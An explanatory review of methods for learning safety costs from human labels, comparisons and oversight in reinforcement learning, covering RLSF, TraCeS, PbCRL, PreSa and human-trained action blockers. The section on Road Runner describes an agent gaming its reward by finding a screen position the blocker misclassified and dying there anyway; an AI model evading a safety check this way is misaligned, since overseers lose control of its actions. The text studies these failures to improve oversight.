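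Novelty sampling is based on the idea that the network is most likely to be wrong about states it has never seen labelled, and its predictions were less accurate on novel trajectories. In one comparison, Chirra and colleagues tested novelty sampling against methods that chose trajectories at random or picked those on which the network was least certain, with queries either spread evenly or concentrated early in training. Novelty sampling did better than all of them with about 1,950 queries, each a full trajectory, compared with 2,000 for the alternatives.

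The total ranged from 647 trajectories for a swimming robot to 7,892 for Point Goal. In Point Goal, the evaluator labelled every state. At 1,000 steps per trajectory, that makes 7.9 million labels, which would take about 274 eight-hour days at one label per second. A person could work faster by marking the start and end of each unsafe stretch in a video, but this would still take far more effort than giving each of the 7,892 trajectories one quick label.

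### How RLSF performed

All the Goal, Push and driving tasks needed a label for every state. In Goal and Push, the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that a label on a longer segment gives little information about which moment was unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in Point Goal, the bias grew considerably and performance dropped. In the driving tasks, the untrained policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have labeled every long segment unsafe, leaving the network with no safe examples.

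One label per run of 500 or 1,000 steps was enough for the other seven tasks, which limit only a robot's position or speed. On one of the speed-limited tasks, RLSF earned a return of 2,783 and broke the limit in 0.05% of steps. The best PPO-Lagrangian run with the true cost function earned 2,947 and broke it in 0.16%.

The results on the harder tasks, with a label for every state, were mixed:

| Task | Cost limit | Best PPO-Lagrangian run with true cost: return / cost | RLSF average: return / cost |
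|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 40 | 26.2 / 34.2 | 24.7 / 35.1 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 27.4 / 41.7 | 24.3 / 41.3 |
| Point Push | 35 | 6.0 / 26.1 | 2.7 / 30.5 |
| Car Push | 35 | 3.1 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 27.7 |

RLSF came close to the oracle in Goal but earned only about half as much in Push. Credit assignment cannot explain that gap, because every state had its own label. RLSF reached roughly 80% of the oracle's performance in seven of the 11 benchmark tasks. Two competing methods, which imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones, did worse overall even though they received feedback on every trajectory. One of them matched or exceeded RLSF's return in the Push tasks, but only by going over the cost limit.

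The driving tests covered a blocked road, a lane change and an overtake on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The reward already included a penalty of 100 for a collision and smaller penalties for leaving the road or driving backwards. An ordinary PPO agent trained on that reward still committed far more violations than RLSF, which was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. However, the simulator treats each car as a moving point, and the other cars do not react to the agent because they follow fixed paths with some random noise.

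Chirra and colleagues also tested whether a learned cost function can be reused, as Ray and his co-authors had conjectured in 2019. They trained a cost function on the simple Point robot, using only what its sensors detected around it, not its own speed or acceleration. They then froze the function and used it to train the four-legged Doggo from scratch, with no new labels. In Doggo Goal, the transferred cost function gave a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at 40.9 for the true cost function. In Doggo Circle, the return was 2.00 compared with 2.69, with violations in 0.18% of steps compared with 0.63%. The robots trained with the transferred function were somewhat slower and safer, as a slightly overcautious cost function should make them. These results are averages over only three training runs.

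### When the threshold is unknown too

RLSF still needs someone to specify how much cost is acceptable. Low and colleagues drop that requirement in TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety), where the evaluator judges by her own standard whether a run has become unacceptable by a given step. According to the lay summary of *TraCeS*, the method is for irreversible violations, such as crashing, entering a forbidden region or using up a total safety budget. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

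The simplest approach learns a cost for each step and a threshold together, and predicts the label from the difference between the threshold and the total cost. Adding the same constant to the threshold and the total cost doesn't change the prediction. For example, a run with a total cost of 20 under a threshold of 25 has the same margin as one with a total cost of 120 under a threshold of 125. The correct pair therefore can't be determined from the labels, and the extra cost may be assigned to harmless steps. Low and colleagues built this method as a baseline and suspect that the ambiguity contributed to its erratic results. Li, Ruan and Geng avoid the problem by fixing the threshold at zero.

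TraCeS instead trains a network that outputs a factor fₜ between 0 and 1 at each step. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. If the first three factors are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.1, the probability is 0.99, then 0.97, then 0.097, so the third step causes most of the drop. The cost of a step is −log fₜ, or 0.01, 0.02 and 2.30 for these three steps. A factor of 1 always means that a step added no evidence of a violation, so the cost scale has a fixed zero.

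This is the same kind of product that collapsed in RLSF, but Low and colleagues still train on the exact likelihood. They add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and they keep each log factor from falling below −7. Their main experiments also supply labels at regular checkpoints within each run, so the network can learn from short stretches as well as long ones.

The network keeps a running summary of past steps because, under a rule that allows 25 unsafe steps, the 26th may look exactly like the ones before it. The policy also receives the summary, so it can behave differently when it has almost used up its allowance. In the experiments, the learned cost tended to peak around the step at which the true total crossed the limit, even though earlier unsafe steps had contributed just as much to that total. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned costs as a signal for training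 the policy and do not claim to recover the hidden cost function.

### A limit on the share of unacceptable runs

The designer still has to choose one number, d, the share of runs that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 0.9. Unlike a cost threshold, d means the same thing whatever the scale of the costs. It also limits the share of unacceptable runs, not just the average cost.

PPO-Lagrangian needs costs that add up over time, whereas the predicted probability is a product. Low and colleagues therefore take logarithms and require that

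average of (−log f₁ − log f₂ − … − log f_T) ≤ −log d,

where T is the length of the run. For d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.105. The average of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average, so any policy that meets this limit has an average predicted probability of at least 0.9.

The converse does not hold. If nine runs in ten have a predicted probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.1, the average is 0.91, which satisfies the original requirement. But the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit, so training would push the policy to be safer than the designer asked. How safe the policy really is depends on how accurate the predictions are.

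### How TraCeS compared with the oracle

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. A script labelled selected runs every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks. The table gives the average reward and true cost on half of the tasks. Hopper is a simulated figure with one leg, and Walker2d is one with two.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | Baseline with learned cost and threshold | TraCeS |
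|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle 2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |
| Drone Run | 459 / 33.2 | 446 / 18.1 | 440 / 13.6 |

TraCeS kept its average cost under 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline did so on five and PPO-Lagrangian on seven. TraCeS earned between 79% and 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on every task except Hopper, where it earned more. RLSF, which was given the threshold, met it on seven of the eight tasks it could run, often by a wide margin.

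TraCeS met the limit more often than an agent with the true cost function, but this reflects the weakness of PPO-Lagrangian as much as the strength of TraCeS. A variant of PPO-Lagrangian called CPPO-PID, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a more responsive controller, met the limit on 11 tasks. The results are also average costs, although TraCeS aims to keep a certain share of runs acceptable. An average of 24.1 in Walker2d does not show whether 90% of runs stayed under 25.

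In another test on four tasks, Low and colleagues raised the hidden limit to 50. TraCeS stayed within the new limit and its costs rose to between 39 and 50, so it had evidently learned the change from the labels. But its reward fell on three of the four tasks, even though a looser limit should allow more reward. The number of labelled runs also differed between the two tests, which may explain some of the drop.

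### How few labels are enough

In the main tests, TraCeS used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled runs per task, plus an initial labelled set to pretrain the network. With only 1,000 runs, it still met the limit on all 12 tasks, but its reward in Walker2d dropped from 2,211 to 1,657. It selected runs for labelling where its cost estimates were most uncertain. When Low and colleagues picked 1,000 runs at random instead, the agent broke the limit in Hopper and Ball Run.

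Labeling checkpoints can take little work. Because a run stays unsafe after a violation, a person only has to mark the moment it went too far, which determines all the other labels. Giving the whole run a single label would be even easier, but it worked less well. With 5,000 such labels per task, TraCeS met the cost limit in Ant and Car Run, slightly exceeded it in Ant Run with a cost of 26.6, and had twice the permitted cost in HalfCheetah.

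Neither algorithm prevents accidents during training, because the agent has to do something dangerous before anyone can label the behavior unsafe. Low and colleagues suggest collecting labels in simulation or from failures discovered after deployment.

The TraCeS paper also includes one small experiment with a human annotator. The task was to keep HalfCheetah from falling over for 150 steps, with the learned safety signal as the only reward. After training on 100 labelled runs, TraCeS kept it upright in 67% of evaluation runs, against 50% for RLSF and 33% for the baseline. Each method had 30 evaluation runs, so these figures represent 20, 15 and 10 successes, and the difference between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be due to chance. Falling over is also much easier to judge than a risky overtake. For judgements like the overtake, TraCeS depends on the annotator keeping a consistent standard,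 and an operator who became stricter over a month of labelling might reject a run in the last week that she would have accepted in the first.

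## Learning a cost from comparisons between behaviours

Comparisons depend less on a constant standard than yes-or-no labels do. The operator who grew stricter over a month would change some of her labels, but she would probably still agree with her earlier self about which of two overtakes was more dangerous. People also tend to find comparing easier than scoring. Chirra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave less consistent feedback when they had to use numbers. Li and colleagues argue that comparisons also take less effort than demonstrations, because the agent supplies the behaviour and the person only has to choose.

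A comparison can also carry information that a label lacks. A robot that touches one more vase than allowed and a robot that drives through ten both get the label "unsafe", but anyone comparing them would say that the second was worse. But comparisons alone cannot show where the limit between safe and unsafe lies. Someone who says that one overtake was worse than another may think that both were safe or that both were unsafe. Methods that learn a safety limit from comparisons therefore usually ask for safety labels as well, so they still depend partly on the annotator's standard.

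### The Bradley-Terry model with costs

The usual way to turn comparisons into a cost function is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives the probability that one option is preferred to another from the difference in their scores. In the safety version, a neural network assigns a cost to each step, and C(τ) is the total for trajectory τ. The probability that a person judges the first of two trajectories to be safer is

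P(τ₁ safer than τ₂) = σ(C(τ₂) − C(τ₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the two costs are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first run has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 3, it is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people gave more probable.

A comparison depends only on the difference between the two runs' costs, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Li and colleagues fix the zero point by treating each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is zero. The probability that a run is safe is then σ(−C(τ)), which is 88% for a learned cost of −2 and 12% for a learned cost of 2. The agent must then keep its average learned cost at or below zero.

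This combination of comparisons and labels was already in use for language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people which of two responses is better overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, annotators judge separately which response is more helpful and which is less harmful, and they also label each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model. A constrained algorithm then trains the language model using both models.

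### How a correct ranking can pass an unsafe policy

Li and colleagues object that the Bradley-Terry model learns a ranking, whereas a constraint in a CMDP limits an average. Two sets of costs can rank every run identically and still have different averages. Suppose that the limit is 20 and that a policy produces ten runs, nine of which cost 10 and one of which costs 150:

| | True cost | True cost minus limit | Learned cost |
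|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine runs | 10 | −10 | −1 |
| The tenth run | 150 | 130 | 2 |
| Average | 24 | 4 | −0.7 |

The policy is unsafe because its average cost is 24. The learned costs correctly rank the bad run as worse than the other nine and have the correct sign for every run, but they average −0.7, so the algorithm would accept the policy.

The learned average would reveal the problem only if the bad run had a learned cost above 9, and training does little to push it that high. At a cost of 2, the model already gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 88%. At 9, the probability would be 99.99%, and each label would push the cost up only about a thousandth as strongly as at 2. The comparisons do not help much either, because in the Bradley-Terry model the gap between two costs depends on how reliably people pick the safer run. Everyone would prefer a run with a cost of 10 to one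 with a cost of 30 or 150, so their answers would not distinguish 30 from 150.

The learned costs can also overestimate how unsafe a policy is. If six runs in ten have a cost of 21 and the other four have a cost of 0, the average is 12.6 and the policy is safe. Learned costs of 1 and −1 would average 0.2, so the algorithm would reject the policy. Li and colleagues expect underestimation to be the usual problem because unsafe events often come in chains. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position for the next few steps, so a few runs end up with very high costs and the distribution is heavy-tailed.

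Their experiments support this. They used a plain Bradley-Terry model to estimate the costs of 5,000 trajectories sampled from the Goal task. The model's average estimate was below the limit, although the true average was above it. Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed this fault. In the Button task, the plain model was right 82% of the time, slightly more often than Li and colleagues' own model at 80%, yet the policy trained on the plain model had a true cost of 50.8, above the limit of 40.

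### Pushing unsafe runs further from the limit

Li and colleagues' method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), addresses this with a dead zone of width δ just above the limit. It replaces the probability σ(C(τ)) with σ(C(τ) − δ) for unsafe runs and keeps the original formula for safe ones. If δ is 1, an unsafe run needs a learned cost of 3 instead of 2 for the model to assign an 88% probability that it is unsafe, so training pushes the learned costs of unsafe runs higher.

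Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, this gives every unsafe run a higher cost than the plain formula would at each stage of training. The proof treats each run's cost as a separate number, although in practice one network produces all of them. The proof also shows only that the learned distribution has a heavier tail than before, not that the tail is correct. In the example above, a dead zone of 1 would raise the bad run from about 2 to about 3 and the average from −0.7 to −0.6, so the unsafe policy would still pass. Catching it would take a dead zone of about 7.

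The width therefore needs tuning, as the results for different values show. Each cell gives the average return and then the true cost:

| Width δ | Goal (limit 20) | Push (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 / 28.1 | 4.2 / 42.5 |
| 0.1 | 24.8 / 27.5 | 3.8 / 40.3 |
| 1 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| 2 | 22.5 / 16.5 | 3.0 / 30.9 |

A width of 1 worked well on both tasks, which suggests that performance isn't extremely sensitive to this setting. But the researchers could see the hidden true cost when they compared widths, and a designer without a cost function could not.

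PbCRL also adjusts δ during policy training to bring the share of recent runs that the model predicts to be unsafe closer to the share that the evaluator labelled unsafe. This can correct a model that puts runs on the wrong side of the limit. It would not help in the ten-run example, where the model and the evaluator both classify one run in ten as unsafe.

A simpler alternative is to keep the plain model and make the limit stricter. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal by generating the labels with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but they report a worse balance of reward and safety than with PbCRL. They add that this may not be possible in practice, because the real limit is implicit in the annotators' judgements and the designer has no number to lower.

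### Making the cost informative, and collecting labels early

An accurate cost model can still give the policy little indication of which behaviour to change if it assigns nearly the same cost to every run. PbCRL therefore adds a term that rewards variation in the cost model's outputs. The term is the variance of the learned costs in a batch divided by a measure of how mixed the preference labels are. The argument for it is that the variance sets an upper bound on how strongly the cost can change the policy. Raising that bound does not guarantee a stronger signal, so the main support for the term comes from the experiments.

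Halfway through training on Goal, the policy had a cost of 18.4 with the variance term and 24.8 without it. By the end, the costs were almost identical, at 18.5 and 18.4, but the return was 23.4 with the term and 20.7 without it. The variance term seems to have sped up training and raised the return, while the dead zone accounts for the final level of safety. When Li and colleagues made the term's weight ten times larger, the final return dropped to 6.5 and the cost rose to 21.9.

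Lastly, PbCRL divides training into two stages. It first trains the cost model on 18,000 queries about runs collected in advance, then on another 2,000 while the policy is learning. An annotator can therefore answer most of the queries before policy training begins. Without the second stage, the true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, over the limit on both.

If each query took a minute, a person would still need about 42 eight-hour days to answer 20,000 of them. Another limitation is that the early runs came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent trained with the true cost function. A designer without that function would have to get her first runs from another agent, whose runs might include fewer behaviours close to the limit, where labels are most useful.

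### How PbCRL compared with plain Bradley-Terry and RLSF

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a script to supply the comparisons and labels. The table also includes RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' label-based method. Each cell again gives return and true cost.

| Task (limit) | Oracle | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 |
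| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PbCRL kept its average cost within the limit on all six tasks, while the plain model did so only on Walker2d, where it also earned more reward than PbCRL. The evidence that the plain model underestimates cost is strongest on the three navigation tasks at the bottom of the table, where it exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the excess was smaller than the variation between training runs. PbCRL's caution barely reduced its reward on Goal and Button, but on Push it earned a third less than the oracle.

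RLSF's return on Goal fell to 5.8, from the 24.7 that Chirra and colleagues reported under a limit of 40. The labels probably account for this drop, which the difference in limits can't explain. Chirra and colleagues used a label for every state on Goal, whereas Li and colleagues, in the appendix to their paper, attribute RLSF's failure to labels on "trajectory-level segments", without giving the segments' length. Coarse labels make RLSF overcautious, and its learned cost on Goal was 89.5 per run when the true cost was 8.2.

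Coarse labels are a defensible choice, since all the methods had the same budget of 20,000 queries, which would cover only 20 runs of 1,000 steps at one label per state. The comparison supports PbCRL where people judge whole runs, but it does not show that PbCRL would beat RLSF if RLSF had the detailed labels it needs on this task.

In two simulated driving tasks with a cost limit of 0.1, PbCRL had a cost of 0.07 on a blocked road and 0.08 in a lane change. The plain model exceeded the limit in both tasks, and RLSF was overcautious and earned less reward. The heavy-tail explanation fits less well here. Li and colleagues measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between each learned cost distribution and the true one. On Goal, the distance was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the plain model, but on the blocked road the two were nearly equal, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the plain model. Some other difference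 between the methods may therefore have kept PbCRL's car within the limit.

Scripted answers also contain no mistakes. When Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the preference labels on Goal, PbCRL's distance rose to 36.8, still well below the plain model's 60.1. At 30%, PbCRL lost its advantage, with a distance of 82.8 against the plain model's 79.6. This test measured only the cost model, not the safety of a policy trained on the corrupted labels.

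PbCRL's one test on human comparisons used the Safe RLHF data and a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose PbCRL's responses for harmlessness in 82.1% of cases, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and rated the two almost equally helpful. Li and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

### Training the policy without a cost model

Small errors in a cost model can add up over a run. An error of 0.02 per step comes to 20 over 1,000 steps, which is the entire allowance on Goal. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) argue that this makes Safe RLHF better suited to language models than to robots, because a language model's complete response can count as a single decision. Their method, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), adjusts the policy directly, without learning a reward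 or cost model.

PreSa works from recorded segments and never acts in the environment during training. For each pair of segments, a person says which did the task better and labels each one safe or unsafe. Nobody has to compare the segments for safety, because Gong and colleagues consider such comparisons scarce and costly to collect. Training then has four parts:

1. Train a reference policy to imitate all the recorded segments, good and bad.
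2. Start the new policy as a copy, and score each segment by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference to take the recorded actions.
3. Change the new policy so that the preferred segment in each pair scores higher than the other, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. At the same time, push the scores of safe segments above the average score and those of unsafe segments below it.

The score in the second part is a constant times the sum, over the segment's steps, of log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], where π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference policy. Suppose the reference brakes half the time when another car cuts in, and the new policy brakes 80% of the time. Each recorded step with braking then adds log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, to the sum, and each step without braking adds log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. A safe segment's score rises only if the new policy makes its actions more likely,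 so fitting the labels and improving the policy are the same operation.

The third and fourth parts can conflict, since the agent may well do the task faster in an unsafe segment. PreSa treats safety as the constraint. It converts each score into a probability that the segment's label is correct and requires the average of these probabilities to reach a chosen level, such as 0.95. A Lagrange multiplier increases the weight on safety whenever the average is below that level.

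That level is harder to interpret than a cost threshold. A value of 0.95 describes how well the policy's scores match the labels, not the share of its runs that will be safe. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, the policy's cost was 13% over the limit at a level of 0.85 and 28% under it at 0.95. The designer can therefore make the policy safer by raising the level, but can't tell from the level how safe it will be. Gong and colleagues also prove that performance on the labelled segments should carry over to new ones. Their proof assumes that both come from the same source, so it doesn't cover situations that only the new policy gets into.

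### PreSa's results in simulation

Gong and colleagues first tested PreSa with 10,000 scripted pairs on each of 38 tasks from three simulators. The table gives the average reward, scaled so that 0 is the lowest return on record and 1 is the highest, followed by the cost as a multiple of the limit. The Safe RLHF column shows results for a version of that method adapted to these tasks. The last column shows results for an agent that imitates only safe trajectories, selected using the true costs.

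| Simulator (tasks) | PreSa | Safe RLHF | Imitating safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21) | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| BulletGym (8) | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

PreSa and the agent that imitated safe runs each met the cost limit on 31 tasks, while Safe RLHF met it on at most 12. Some of PreSa's failures were large, with costs 5.9 times the limit on Hopper and 4.1 times on HalfCheetah. The paper's main comparison omits both tasks and shows PreSa's average cost on ten SafetyGym tasks as below the limit. Safe RLHF earned more reward in all three simulators, but mostly by exceeding the limit.

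PreSa needed fewer than 10,000 pairs to keep its average cost within the limit on BulletGym. The average cost was twice the limit with 100 pairs, 1.09 times the limit with 500 and 0.84 times with 2,000, after which more data made little difference. Comparisons between unsafe segments were also useful. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, the average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Wrong safety labels did more harm on some tasks than on others. With 20% of the safety labels flipped, the circling drone went over its cost limit, while a ball rolling on a straight course stayed just within its limit.

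Direct optimisation can also make an existing policy safer. PREFINE, a 2026 method by Verma, Kulur and Chawla, generates alternative trajectories from the policy to get safer and less safe behaviour to compare. They report that it cut constraint violations and catastrophic failures by more than 60% while keeping the policy's original reward.

### PreSa's results with human judges

Gong and colleagues also trained PreSa on human feedback for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. The annotators judged task completion, safety and overall quality in separate sessions, with the segments in a new random order each time, so that one answer would not influence the next. People also evaluated the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each run.

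| Method | Safe runs, intersection | Safe runs, U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% |
| Trained on overall preferences only | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% |

The judges also preferred PreSa's driving for task completion on both tasks. The middle row shows contrastive preference learning, which PreSa uses for its comparisons, trained on the annotators' overall judgements. Its lower scores support asking annotators about safety separately, as Safe RLHF does. But PreSa also had more information, with two safety labels for every pair as well as a comparison. The sample was also small, with ten drives from each of three training runs, so the seven-point gap at the intersection amounts to about two drives. Even the best policy drove unsafely in roughly one drive in seven.

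Many existing datasets also lack separate safety labels. They record only which behaviour people preferred, and those people had different aims. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* tries to recover the safety criteria these people share and apply them to new tasks.

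## Blocking dangerous actions during training

Labels and comparisons arrive only after the agent has erred, which is acceptable when the error causes minor damage but not when it could injure someone. Training in a simulator helps if the simulator is accurate, but in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) consider it infeasible for many tasks to simulate people, who change their behaviour in response to the agent. They propose that a person watch the agent and block each catastrophic action before it happens. Most later work on blocking starts from their scheme.

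### From a human overseer to a trained blocker

Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner may drive too slowly, for example, but may not hit anyone. The overseer doesn't have to define the danger any further, because her decisions define it. Training has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the overseer looks at it together with the current state.
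2. If the action is catastrophic, she sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
3. The program records the state, the proposed action and whether she blocked it.
4. A classifier called the blocker learns to predict her decisions from these records.
5. Once the blocker does well on records it has not seen, it replaces her and checks every action from then on.

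Missing a catastrophe defeats the blocker's purpose, while a false alarm only slows learning. The researchers therefore start with a very low threshold, so that the blocker stops even slightly suspicious actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the task. The agent learns only from the penalty, whereas later methods for self-driving also learn from the action the person substitutes.

### Results in three Atari games

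Saunders and colleagues chose one event to treat as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games, since nothing in these games is really catastrophic. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not die on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down. The blocker then replaced them for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

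The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with it, and they still played well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Even after a fiftyfold reduction, the remaining risk accumulates. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) measures an agent's safety by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If every frame carries the same independent risk of 0.0001, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 frames.

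The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe attempted by agents with different designs from the one it was trained on, including an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the danger in Pong, a paddle near the bottom of the screen, is very easy to recognise.

### Why a penalty alone did not last

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so the agent could never make up for a catastrophe. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

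To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent trained with the blocker still attempted a catastrophe. They varied whether the agent picked actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable action, and whether its network was still learning. The table gives attempts per 100 episodes.

| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
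|---|---|---|
| Random, by probability | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always the most probable | 7.9 | 0 |

Always taking the most probable action made the relapses more frequent while the agent was learning, which suggests that random choices did not cause them. Only switching off learning reduced the rate. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new examples. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Switching off learning therefore helps identify the cause but does not fix the problem, since it could freeze the policy when that probability is high.

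Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that an agent forgets a danger as it gets better at avoiding it, because the danger appears less often in its training data. A self-driving car with this problem would have to hit pedestrians occasionally to keep avoiding them. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, so a record of its last million frames would contain only about ten examples.

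Their remedy is a separate "fear model", which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, even when dangerous states have become rare. Its prediction lowers the value the agent assigns to entering a state. On toy problems, agents with a fear model learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and lost fewer lives. But the fear model needs real catastrophes to learn from, whereas a blocker can learn from catastrophes that a person prevented.

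### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the agent, and an agent that dies at the right moment gets to repeat part of the first level. This can earn more points than playing the second level, which takes a long time to master, so the reward encouraged the deaths that the overseer had forbidden.

An early version of the blocker stopped the agent from getting killed in the usual way, and deaths stayed rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent began to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker misclassified this position because it looked unlike the other positions. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

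The researchers did not realize the labels needed checking until a wave of deaths occurred. They then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames that had trained the blocker. After retraining, the average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The blocker's errors matter more than one would expect from its accuracy on old records, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. If the blocker allows a forbidden action that earns a reward, training makes the agent take that action more often. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

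A change of surroundings can cause similar problems. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested agents on small grids not used in training, each with one square of lava. A blocker reduced the number of runs that ended in the lava. But when the agents had trained on more than 100 grids, those with a blocker reached the goal less often than those without, possibly because of false alarms.

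### What it costs to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time by multiplying three numbers:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the blocker.

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and training the blocker required 120 examples of these attempts. Collecting them would therefore take 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds of oversight, or about 4.4 hours.

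The safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to train a blocker for its remaining mistakes. The number of observations per catastrophe was small only because the agent was new and kept making mistakes. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it made about 100,000 observations per catastrophe. At that rate, an overseer would need about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour days, to collect the same 120 examples.

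Some dangers also appear only late in a game. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge can die by walking off a ledge, and the researchers estimated that algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds a frame, a person would need two and a half years to watch them all.

Blocking can make examples of dangerous actions scarce. After the overseer stopped the Space Invaders agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, so she rarely had a chance to block shots at the other two. The researchers estimated that waiting for it to move would have taken 70 hours of labelling. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

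Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used similar methods on simulated robots in *Look Before You Leap*. They hid the penalty for collisions during the labelling phase so that the agent would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and they sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and labelling took three to five hours per task. Deliberately creating close calls with a real robot would be safe only if the overseer caught every one.

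### Dangers that need early action

The agent could still avoid all three Atari catastrophes at the last moment. When failure becomes unavoidable several steps earlier, a blocker that recognises only the last action before the catastrophe intervenes too late.

Xu and colleagues showed the difference with a simulated puck that must not enter a forbidden area. In one version, the puck can stop within one step. In the other, it can lose only 8% of its maximum speed per step, so at full speed it has to start braking about 13 steps ahead. Their adaptation of the 2017 scheme prevented catastrophes in the first version but failed in the second. It also did not reliably protect a robot arm or a four-legged robot.

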